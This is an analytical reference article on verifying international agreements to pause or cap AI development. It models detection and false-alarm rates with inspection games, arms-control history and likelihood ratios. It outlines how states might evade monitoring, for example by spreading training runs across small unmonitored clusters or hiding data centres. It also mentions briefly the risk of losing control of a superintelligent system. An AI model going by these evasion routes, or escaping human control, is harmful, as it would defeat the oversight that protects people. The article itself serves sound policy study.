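# How accurate verification must be in agreements to restrain AI: inspection games and imperfect monitoring

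## What an AI restraint agreement has to verify

An AI restraint agreement is an agreement between states, or between the companies that develop AI, to pause, cap or slow that development. Its supporters mostly fear that AI capabilities will grow faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the resulting systems, and they say that no company or country wants to slow down alone. An agreement helps with this reluctance only if each party can find out whether the others are complying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Every such process will sometimes miss a party that cheats and sometimes flag a party that did nothing wrong. How accurate verification must be depends on how often either error can happen before the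 agreement stops working.

### Proposals and their status

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the computing used in each training run, the process that produces a new AI model. The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. The coalition would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would train under its monitoring, and below 10²² anyone could train freely. The upper limit is low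 by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a scenario in which Washington and Beijing act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040, where the authors would otherwise expect it in 2030. They offer it as a recommendation and not as a prediction. Where the MIRI draft squeezes computing, Plan A lets data centres multiply and holds back progress in algorithms, so its inspectors would have far more activity to watch. (How much of the world's computing they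 could cover is a matter for the section on what inspections detect.)

"Pacing the frontier" is a looser idea. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter under that title, also in July 2026. The blogger thezvi, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that it asks only for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, and does not call for a slowdown now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators standing access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei sees the embedded evaluators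 as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, but doubted that companies would hold back while unsure of their competitors.

There is still no agreement on a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes domestic legislation with speed limits. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would last, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland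 wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate hard for something like Plan A or the MIRI draft.

As of early December 2026, no agreement between states limits the development of AI, and the closest agreements are modest. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Six American AI companies signed an accord with the White House, but it binds no foreign government. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and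 concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The obstacles to verification are technical as well as political. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mechanisms it reviews vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

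### What would count as a violation

The acts an inspector looks for depend on the agreement's terms. Under rules like those in the MIRI draft, an inspector looks for three main acts, each of which leaves different traces.

An unreported training run is a run above the reporting limit that the developer never submitted for approval. A developer could carry one out without a secret building, using clusters small enough to go unmonitored. The MIRI draft leaves up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a rough calculation made for this reference suggests that sixteen would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A hundred such clusters sharing the work without loss would pass 10²⁴ in about a week. Whether developers can spread training so widely is uncertain, but Harack and colleagues plan for the bad case, in which they can do so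 at little cost and inspectors must account for small data centres as well as large ones.

A party can misuse a data centre that it has declared to inspectors. The operator might claim that the chips only run existing models for users (inference) while secretly training a new model on some of them. Or it might get approval for one training run and carry out a much larger one. Scher and colleagues would begin chip monitoring by distinguishing inference from training. They hope to use tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, but expect to need inspectors with continuing physical access at first.

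A hidden data centre is a facility that a party should have declared but did not. Under the MIRI draft, seventeen H100s in an unmonitored warehouse would break the rule whatever they were computing, so an inspector would not have to establish what the chips did. Finding the warehouse is harder. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, power-consumption data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party demands of a site it suspects.

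The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. A few people with modest hardware could break that rule, and counting chips would do little to expose them.

### The inspector's two errors

The inspector is the side that checks compliance, and the inspected party is the side being checked. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both.

Ticket inspection on a tram line without barriers has the same structure. Inspectors board a few of the trams. They miss a violation when they don't catch a fare dodger, and they raise a false alarm when they fine a passenger who paid because the phone with their ticket has run out of battery.

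Two probabilities describe the inspectors' accuracy. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that they raise an alarm when the inspected party is cheating, so the chance of a missed violation is 1 − *p*. The false-alarm probability, *q*, is the chance that they raise an alarm when the party is complying. A high *p* alone does not make an alarm informative. Inspectors who always raise an alarm have a *p* of 1 and a *q* of 1, so their alarms give no evidence of whether the party is cheating.

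Detection and false alarm probabilities both need a time period. If a violation lasts a year and inspectors have an independent 10% chance of noticing it each month, they catch it with probability 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A 1% chance each month gives an honest party about an 11% chance of at least one accusation in the year. A claim that a method is "90% reliable" therefore means little without the period and the type of error the figure describes.

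Better instruments would reduce these errors but not remove them, because even an instrument that works perfectly can give a noisy signal, meaning a reading that could come from either a party that complies or one that cheats. A power meter at a data centre, for example, can measure electricity use exactly without showing whether the chips are training a forbidden model, because answering users' questions can also draw a great deal of power. Nuclear test-ban negotiators faced the same problem, since a seismometer can record a tremor accurately and still leave open whether an earthquake or a bomb caused it.

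Secrecy also makes monitoring noisier. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for sensitive work, so a government may have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out of a building. It may also be hiding a training run there, and its refusal looks the same from outside in either case. A state can open its data centres to inspectors but has no simple way to show that it has no others. If inspectors examine only a sample of sites, they can also miss a violation at a site they did not visit, however careful their work is.

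Some noise in the evidence comes from the inspected party. A cheater picks times and places where the evidence will look innocent, which makes cheating harder to measure than a natural process. An honest developer may also miscount and end a run slightly above the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who raises an alarm would then have the facts right, but whether the alarm is false depends on whether the agreement prohibits all runs above the limit or only intentional violations. The parties would do well to settle that before signing.

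### Inspection games and the four payoffs

Researchers have studied such situations since the 1960s as inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector verifying that another party is keeping a legal obligation, when that party may have an interest in breaking it and will do so strategically. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the field's history into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, analysts worked on a nuclear test ban, emphasising game theory and paying less attention to measurement errors. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors had to compare the nuclear material recorded in a plant's books with the amount they could measure, a method called material accountancy. Because measurements vary, analysts built statistical decision theory into their models. The third phase began around 1985 and included far-reaching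 verification agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, as well as perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. Researchers turned to the connection between technical findings and political decisions. Harack and colleagues see some encouragement in this history, because new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of politically possible deals and eventually helped to produce the missile treaty of 1987.

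An inspection game differs from factory quality control because the inspected party has its own goals. Each party to a mutual agreement has four possible payoffs, which are numbers that represent how good each outcome is by that party's own judgment, all things considered.

| | The other side complies | The other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A party complies** | *C*: mutual compliance | *S*: complying while the other cheats |
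| **A party cheats** | *T*: undetected cheating | *R*: an open race |

On the tram, *C* is a paid ride when everyone else pays too, which keeps the service running, and *T* is a free ride on the same service. *R* is a ride on trams that have fallen into disrepair because nobody pays. *S* is a ride on those run-down trams for the one passenger who still buys a ticket.

The usual assumption is that *T* is the highest payoff, followed by *C*, *R* and then *S*, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each party gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual compliance to a race. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied the term to the companies whose employees signed the July letter. With AI, the gap between *T* and *S* could be very wide because the cheater may be seeking breakout, a secret advance that gives a decisive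 lead unless the others answer it in time.

People disagree about whether *T* exceeds *C*. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could plausibly kill everyone, including the builder, and a government that fully shared this view would have little to gain from cheating. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a version of this question with two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The only equilibrium is a race when that risk is low and restraint when it is high, and either can happen in between. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities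 for a while.

So the temptation to cheat depends partly on how dangerous each side believes AI to be, and a government can keep that belief secret. A careful designer will assume that *T* is larger than *C* and rely on inspection to deter cheating. The amount of inspection needed depends on the deterrence threshold, which is the lowest detection probability at which cheating is no longer worthwhile, given the false-alarm probability and the four payoffs.

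## How much detection is enough to deter cheating

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to a pause, and one of them is considering a secret training run. If it complies, it gets *C* unless a false alarm ends the agreement. If it cheats, it gets *T* unless the inspectors catch it. At the deterrence threshold, complying and cheating are equally attractive.

### Deriving the threshold

Assume for now that the other side complies, and that any alarm, true or false, ends the agreement and starts an open race. A party that complies avoids a false alarm with probability 1 − *q* and gets *C*. Otherwise it gets *R*. Its expected payoff, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

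(1 − *q*)*C* + *qR*.

A party that cheats goes unnoticed with probability 1 − *p* and gets *T*. Otherwise it too gets *R*, so its expected payoff is

(1 − *p*)*T* + *pR*.

Complying pays if the honest party's expected payoff is at least as large as the cheater's. Subtracting *R* from both gives the deterrence condition:

(1 − *p*)(*T* − *R*) ≤ (1 − *q*)(*C* − *R*).

Here *T* − *R* is how much better undetected cheating is than a race, and *C* − *R* is how much better mutual restraint is than a race. Solving for *p* shows that the detection probability must be at least 1 − (1 − *q*)(*C* − *R*)/(*T* − *R*). The payoff *S* drops out because a party deciding whether to cheat on an honest partner cannot be the one left behind.

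Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives example payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between a leading country and a follower. Each country values its survival at 1 and sole strategic control at 4, and expects half the value of control, or 2, if both pause or both advance. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoff from mutual restraint, *C*, is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives 3.2 for advancing alone (*T*), 1.0 for a race (*R*) and 0.6 for pausing while the other country advances (*S*). Gan presents the values as illustrative and says that no evidence guides those for survival and control.

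With these payoffs, *C* − *R* is 1.5 and *T* − *R* is 2.2. If there are no false alarms, *p* must be at least 1 − 1.5/2.2, or about 32%. Gan reaches the same figure in a model where every finding is truthful. The false-alarm term is new to this reference, as are the calculations below that are not attributed to anyone else.

If *q* is 10%, the threshold rises to 39%. False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce the reward for honesty, and a party that expects to be accused anyway has less to lose by cheating. An inspector can't choose a high *p* and a low *q* independently, because with given instruments, raising one usually raises the other. The identification curve in the next section describes this tradeoff.

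In a mutual agreement, a false alarm against either country could end the deal. This doesn't change the detection threshold, because a mistaken accusation of the rival is equally likely whether or not the first country cheats, so it reduces the expected gains from cheating and from complying in the same proportion. But it makes the agreement less durable. If *q* is 10% for each country and errors are independent, the agreement has an 81% chance of surviving when both comply.

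Meeting the threshold makes restraint stable once both sides practise it, but it does not bring restraint about. As Gan points out, racing by both sides remains an equilibrium even with inspectors in place. A country that expects its partner to cheat has no reason to hold back.

### How a bigger prize raises it

Gan's *T* is only 0.7 above *C*. People who expect superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would put it far higher. The table gives the lowest detection probability that deters cheating as *T* varies, with *C* fixed at 2.5 and *R* at 1.0.

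| Payoff from undetected cheating (*T*) | No false alarms | *q* = 10% | *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 39% | 52% |
| 6 | 70% | 73% | 79% |
| 20 | 92% | 93% | 94% |

With a large prize the threshold is high whatever the false-alarm probability, and only very good inspection deters.

In Gan's formulas, *T* cannot rise to 20 while *C* stays at 2.5, because a country that values control more also places more value on the half it keeps under the agreement. If the value of control rises from 4 to 10, *T* becomes 8, *C* becomes 5.2 and *R* becomes 2.8, which puts the threshold at 54%. The threshold never passes 70%, however high the value of control. A threshold of 92% therefore fits a government that wants dominance for its own sake and values half the control at much less than half the value of sole control.

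The weaker of two unequal countries is harder to deter from cheating. If one side expects 35% of control and the other 65%, with Gan's other values unchanged, the detection probability must be at least 48% to deter the weaker side but only 9% to deter the stronger. The weaker country has more to gain from a secret advance because restraint preserves its weak position. If both countries accept identical inspections, those inspections must be accurate enough to deter the weaker one.

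*T* also depends on the size of the violation. During the debate over SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told senators that Soviet cheating faced a "double bind". Cheating small enough to go unnoticed would be too small to matter militarily, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. In Brown's argument, *p* and *T* both rise as the violation grows.

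Allan Krass recounts this argument in *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and describes a case that is difficult for it. Under one proposal, a halt to making nuclear explosives would have counted as adequately verifiable if inspectors could probably detect secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Production at that limit, one per cent of the stockpile a year, would have been enough for at least 1,000 warheads, and Brown doubted that any president could defend that margin in public.

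The trade-off cheaters face between hiding a violation and gaining much from it looks even weaker for AI. Clusters small enough to go unmonitored might together complete a forbidden training run, and research into better algorithms is harder still to detect. Inspectors can't ignore small violations when these can bring large gains.

### Penalties in place of detection

So far an accused party has suffered nothing worse than a return to the race. An agreement could add sanctions, such as a cut-off from chip supplies or foreign markets. Write *K* for what an accused party ends up with, race and sanctions together, so that *K* is below *R*. Putting *K* in the place of *R*, complying pays if

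(1 − *p*)(*T* − *K*) ≤ (1 − *q*)(*C* − *K*).

With Gan's other payoffs and no false alarms, a *K* of 0 lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 32% to 22%, and a *K* of −10 lowers it to 5%.

Honest parties sometimes suffer the penalty too. A country will join only if complying is worth at least as much as the race it would face without an agreement, so (1 − *q*)*C* + *qK* must be at least *R*. This requires *q* to be at most 60% if *K* is 0, and at most 12% if *K* is −10.

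Just inside that limit, the agreement already gives an honest country little more than the race would. With a *K* of −10 and a *q* of 10%, the country expects 1.25 from the agreement and 1.0 from the race. It would expect 2.35 from the agreement if an accusation only restarted the race. The false alarms also raise the deterrence threshold back from 5% to 15%.

If inspectors catch only 20% of cheats and falsely accuse 5% of honest parties, any penalty *K* from about −1.3 down to −27 deters cheating and still leaves the agreement worth joining. If they falsely accuse 15%, no penalty does both, because deterrence would need a *K* below about −8.7 and countries would refuse to join at anything below −7.5. Heavy penalties can make up for weak detection only when false alarms are rare, and no penalty deters cheating if inspectors accuse the honest as often as the guilty.

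It is also hard to see who would impose a *K* of −10 on the United States or China. No one has to enforce a return to the race, because a country that discovers its partner racing does better to race too (*R* exceeds *S*). Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so it might hold back. Penalties are more promising within one country, where the government can take away a company's licence.

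### Deterrence and assurance

At the threshold, a party is indifferent between cheating and complying, and if it cheats, it usually succeeds. Gan notes that with a detection probability of 32%, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. A detection probability high enough for deterrence can therefore be much too low for assurance, which means protecting the honest side if someone cheats anyway. Keeping an attempted breakout's chance of success below 10% requires a detection probability above 90%.

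A government might cheat despite the odds because it values the gains more than the inspector guessed or underestimates the inspectors. A military service or a company may also cheat without the leadership's approval, in which case the government's payoffs don't determine the decision.

Krass raises the same choice for arms control in the SIPRI study, asking whether a verifier should demand a high probability of detection, "say 90 per cent", or rely on a probability as low as 30% to deter a violator. His 30% is close to Gan's threshold, but he chose it as an illustration and attached no payoffs to it. He thinks there is no objective answer, because it depends on how hostile the parties are and how damaging a successful or failed violation would be. He also argues that the simplifications that make game-theoretic models solvable make them useless for real verification problems. His criticism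 is a fair warning against treating 32% as a target. The inequality is more useful for showing how far, and in which direction, the required detection probability moves when a payoff changes.

American officials relied on both standards, assurance and deterrence, in 1979. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA (1979), wrote to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that American intelligence could monitor most of SALT II well enough to be confident that the Soviets could not gain a substantial strategic advantage by cheating. For the few provisions it could not monitor so well, Turner expected the Soviets' own view of "risks versus gains" to deter them from cheating.

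Two months later the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) graded how confidently the United States could monitor the provisions. The committee found that, under the Soviet practices of the time, the United States could monitor most limits on numbers of weapons with "high or high-moderate confidence". Limits on weapons' qualities were harder to monitor, and a few provisions could be monitored with only low confidence. A footnote explained that these ratings described uncertainties in monitoring, such as probabilities of detection, and not military significance. The published findings gave no percentages, so readers could not tell whether "high" was nearer to 70% or 95%.

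Let *u* be the probability that the other side will cheat whatever the inspectors do, and assume there are no false alarms. A country that joins and complies gets *C* with probability 1 − *u*. With probability *u* it faces a cheater, and gets *R* if the inspectors catch the cheater and *S* if they don't. With Gan's payoffs and a 32% chance of detection, joining is better than racing as long as *u* is below 85%. This threshold is so high because *S* (0.6) is not much worse than *R* (1.0).

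Suppose *S* is instead −10, for a country that thinks a rival's breakout would end its independence. At 32% detection, it should join only if *u* is below about 17%. At 90% detection, it could accept a *u* of up to 58%. The more a government fears being left behind, the more detection it needs to protect itself, even if the deterrence threshold stays the same.

Deterrence also depends on what a would-be cheater believes *p* to be, whereas assurance depends on what *p* really is. A secret monitoring method therefore gives assurance without deterrence, and a bluff does the reverse. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence touched on a related problem when it recommended that outside experts devise Soviet cheating schemes, knowing only about as much of American intelligence methods as the Soviets were likely to know.

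A 90% chance of detection is easier to reach if a cheater has to pass several checks. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University made this case in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). They called verification adequate when the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation, and they gave an example that exceeded this standard. A new Soviet missile would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, its chance of missing all four would be 6%.

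A secret AI project has stages too, because its owner must obtain chips, power them, train a model and use it. Four independent checks, each with a 10% chance of detecting a project, would together catch 34% of such projects, just above Gan's threshold. But the 34% figure assumes the checks are independent, and a state that has built a data centre underground to hide it from satellites has probably also thought about how to hide the chip purchases. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the four wrongly flags an honest party 2% of the time, at least one will do so about 8% of the time.

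### The dispute over the gain from cheating

All these thresholds assume that a party would want to cheat if it could do so undetected. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford argue that this does not hold for superintelligence. The case for racing to build it assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a race invites a pre-emptive attack by the rival, risks losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat great powers, and gives whoever runs the project enough power to overturn their own country's institutions.

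They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In a trust dilemma *C* is larger than *T*, so a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back as well. It races only because it fears that the rival is racing. Their example gives 10 to each side for mutual restraint, 2 to a lone racer, 1 to each side in a race and 0 to the country left behind. (The numbers produce a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell of their table.)

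With those payoffs, the deterrence condition no longer sets a minimum detection rate. Even if inspectors never caught anyone and falsely accused honest parties 80% of the time, complying would be worth 2.8 and cheating 2.

Inspectors would still be useful, because they could reassure each country that its rival is holding back. With the example's payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 9 chance, or about 11%, that its rival is doing the same. This calculation underlies Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". But the result depends on their payoffs, in which a race is almost as bad as defeat. If the country left behind got −5 instead of 0, the required confidence would rise to 43%.

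Another of their illustrations is closer to how a worried government might reason. Suppose Washington sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington does not. Washington regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it builds. To change that decision, verification would have to lower Washington's estimate of the chance that China will build it to below 10%.

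Of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman list, loss of control gives the most support to the claim that *C* exceeds *T*, and so to the case for a trust dilemma. Pre-emptive attack does not belong in *T*, the payoff from undetected cheating, because a rival can attack a project only after finding out about it. Their claim that a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide is a reason to think *p* is high, but it does not make an undetected project less attractive. Concentration of power would harm citizens, but it would do much less harm to the leaders who would hold the power and who decide whether to cheat.

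Gan's formulas show how large that risk would have to be if everything else stayed the same. If the probability of catastrophe when one country advances alone is 20%, a country gains by cheating undetected, and the probability of detection must reach 32% to deter it. At 34%, *T* falls to 2.5, the same as *C*, and beyond that point the game is a trust dilemma in which deterrence requires no detection. If a government put the risk from its own secret project at just over 10%, scarcely more than the risk from a pause, the threshold would be about 44%.

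Onni Aarne and James Petrie studied the same question for an agreement that monitors AI chips through a secure processor built into each one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. They write U(W) for the value of winning the race, P(doom) for the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) for the chance that the first country to defect goes on to win. The agreement is stable if

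U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

They think it is reasonable to assume that U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) is at least 10%. Monitoring is then enough to deter defection if it keeps a defector's chance of winning below 74%. They find it plausible that chip-based monitoring would reveal a violation quickly enough to keep it below that level.

Their formula contains no *p*, but we can derive it by assuming that an undetected cheater is sure to win and that a cheater caught in time returns to even odds. In their example, *C* is then 1, *T* is 1.35 and *R* is 0.675, which gives a deterrence threshold of 52%.

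The result is very sensitive to the size of the prize, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If U(W) is 2, the threshold jumps to 89%. In this model, a larger prize makes cheating more tempting and also makes an open race, with its even odds of winning, nearly as good as the agreement. Above a U(W) of about 2.2, a country prefers the race outright, and no amount of detection will keep it in the agreement. A higher risk of catastrophe lowers the threshold, which drops back to 50% if U(W) is 2 and the chance of catastrophe is one in three.

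The argument therefore depends heavily on setting U(W) at 1.5, which Aarne and Petrie chose as a compromise. A state that cares only about keeping what it has would put U(W) near 1. A state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put it between 2 and 10, depending on how much it expected to hold under the agreement. They also acknowledge that they treated conquest by a rival as equal to catastrophe, though most states would rather lose to humans than to an AI system. Correcting this would make cheating somewhat more tempting.

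They give another reason to doubt that the situation is a trust dilemma. Their formula implies that a high enough risk of catastrophe removes the temptation to cheat, however sure the cheater is of winning. They call this unrealistic, because a cheater with a long lead could use some of it to make its system safer. A secret project with no close rival may be less dangerous than a race, and if its leaders think so, *T* rises again.

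A government can keep private how dangerous it thinks AI is, so a treaty designer has to allow for the less worried of the two governments. That government has more reason to cheat and is more likely to build an AI it cannot control.

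## How strong the evidence must be before an accusation

Inspectors choose how much evidence they will require before they accuse anyone, and that choice sets both the detection probability and the false-alarm probability.

Suppose inspectors at a declared data centre combine power readings, chip counts and staff interviews into one score, where a higher score points more strongly to a hidden training run. They raise an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold. An honest operator's score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Cheating raises the mean to 2 and leaves the spread unchanged. With a threshold of 1, inspectors catch 84% of cheats and accuse 16% of honest operators. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts false alarms to 2.3%, but detection falls to 50%. At a threshold of 3, false alarms fall to 0.1% and detection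 to 16%. The figures for this example, here and below, were calculated for this reference.

### The identification curve

The identification curve plots every such pair, with *q* on the horizontal axis and *p* on the vertical. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, took the name from seismologists who distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes. Engineers call the same graph the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

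An inspector who never accuses anyone is at (0, 0) on this graph, and one who always accuses is at (1, 1), so every curve runs between those two corners. Inspectors who ignore the evidence and accuse at random are on the diagonal, because they accuse the guilty and the innocent at the same rate. A perfect system's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. A system whose curve lies above another's everywhere lets inspectors catch more cheats while accusing fewer honest parties. O'Neill points out that a system that gathers everything an older one did, and more, is always better in this sense.

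The slope of the curve measures the strength of the evidence at the threshold. If inspectors lower the threshold slightly, scores that used to fall just short now raise an alarm. The detection probability rises by the chance that a cheater produces such a score, and the false-alarm probability rises by the chance that an honest party does. The slope is the first chance divided by the second, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the party is cheating than if it is complying. In the example, a score of 1 has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. A score of 2 has a ratio of about 7, and a score of 3 about 55. Moving right along the curve means accepting weaker evidence, so the curve flattens.

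Inspectors can also use the likelihood ratio to build the score. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that accusing whenever the ratio passes a cut-off gives the highest possible detection probability for each false-alarm probability. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) concludes from this that no other way of reading the same evidence can produce a higher curve on the graph.

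Inspectors with several sources of evidence can catch more cheating by pooling the evidence than by setting a separate alarm for each source. Four independent indicators that each shift by one standard deviation under cheating are together as good as a single indicator that shifts by two. With a false-alarm probability of 0.7%, inspectors who pool the four would catch 32% of cheats. If they instead acted whenever any one of four separate alarms went off, they would catch only about 10% at the same overall false-alarm rate.

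Which of two verification systems is better can depend on how strong the evidence must be before an accusation. O'Neill calls a system "sluggish" if it rarely raises an alarm but is highly credible when it does, and "hair-trigger" if it suits an inspector who is quick to accuse. Drilling for radioactivity wherever a seismic network reports a suspicious tremor would make the network more sluggish, because false alarms would nearly vanish while some explosions would still go unnoticed. Challenge inspections of suspected data centres would probably have a similar effect. A sluggish system that catches 40% of cheats with almost no false alarms is enough to deter a party with Gan's payoffs, which put the deterrence threshold at 32%, but it is far from enough if the prize for cheating is large.

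Drawing a real curve is difficult. Seismologists can plot one from records of past earthquakes and explosions, though O'Neill notes that nobody had tried to conceal those explosions. Where the evidence rests partly on human judgement, he thinks the curves may be more useful for clarifying ideas than for making decisions. Even so, they show the false alarm rate that comes with each detection probability, which a single number leaves out. According to O'Neill, Harold Brown explained the American intelligence ratings in 1979 by detection probability alone, with "high confidence" meaning 90% or more, so an agency could get that rating by declaring a violation on almost any evidence.

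### Adding what the inspector already believed

The likelihood ratio describes the evidence. To find out how likely it is that the party cheated, inspectors have to combine the ratio with what they believed beforehand, and Bayes' rule does this by multiplication:

odds of cheating after the evidence = odds of cheating before it × likelihood ratio.

If a government initially thinks there is a 5% chance of cheating, the odds are 1 to 19. A score of 2 multiplies those odds by about 7, which raises the probability to 28%. A score of 3 would raise it to 74%. A government that started at 50% would be at 88% after a score of 2. Two governments can therefore read the same report correctly and still disagree about whether a third has cheated.

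The prior probability of guilt matters most when cheats are rare among many suspects. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gave an example for American security agencies. Suppose 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators, and the agency sets its lie detector to catch 16 of them. Even if the test were more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in the field, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees, so only about 1% of those who failed would be guilty. The Council also considered a weaker test that catches half of all liars. Among criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, 81% of those who fail this test are lying, but if only one person in 1,000 is guilty, 0.4% of those who fail are lying.

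Data centres could present the same problem. Suppose a country has 1,000 declared sites, one of which hides a forbidden training run, and cheating shifts the evidence from a site by 2 standard deviations. To keep the chance of any false accusation against the country at 1%, inspectors would have to set the threshold for each site at about 4.3 standard deviations, which would leave them about a 1% chance of catching the guilty site. This assumes independent errors and one look at each site. Inspectors who must watch many places need either very clear evidence or a second, more thorough check of the sites that look suspicious.

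O'Neill sets out the standard way to decide whether to accuse, which is to compare the expected payoffs of accusing and keeping quiet. With Gan's payoffs, a country that complies and accuses its partner gets 1.0, the value of an open race, whether or not the partner is guilty. If it keeps quiet, it gets 2.5 when the partner is honest and 0.6 when the partner is cheating. Accusing is better only if the probability of cheating is above 79%. A government that initially put that probability at 5% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 71, which in the example means a score above 3.1. At that threshold it would catch 13% of cheats.

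But a 13% chance of detection is well below the 32% needed to deter cheating. The calculation treated the 5% as fixed, even though a partner who learned how much evidence the government demanded would have good reason to cheat. O'Neill calls this kind of reasoning "myopic" because it ignores how the other side will respond to one's own rule.

### The deterrence line

The deterrence condition of the previous section can go on the same graph. A party complies if

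*p* ≥ 1 − (1 − *q*)(*C* − *R*)/(*T* − *R*).

The boundary is a straight line through (1, 1), because a party that will be accused whatever it does gains nothing by honesty. At the left edge of the graph, where there are no false alarms, the line starts at the threshold already calculated, which is 32% with Gan's payoffs and 92% if *T* is 20. A verification system is adequate if its identification curve rises above the line somewhere. Each point on the curve above the line corresponds to a threshold for accusation that deters violations.

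The height at the left edge equals the gain from undetected cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) uses the same fraction for an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. An attacker goes ahead if the probability of retaliation is below this fraction. The paper compares voting rules by how often they lead to justified and to mistaken retaliation.

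Rearranging the condition gives

(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) ≤ (*C* − *R*)/(*T* − *R*).

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a clean report, which is the probability that a cheater gets one divided by the probability that an honest party does. Deterrence depends on cheaters rarely getting a clean report, and does not depend directly on how convincing an alarm is. A threshold that makes accusations convincing can therefore be too high to deter cheating, because a government that accuses only on overwhelming evidence lets most cheaters through.

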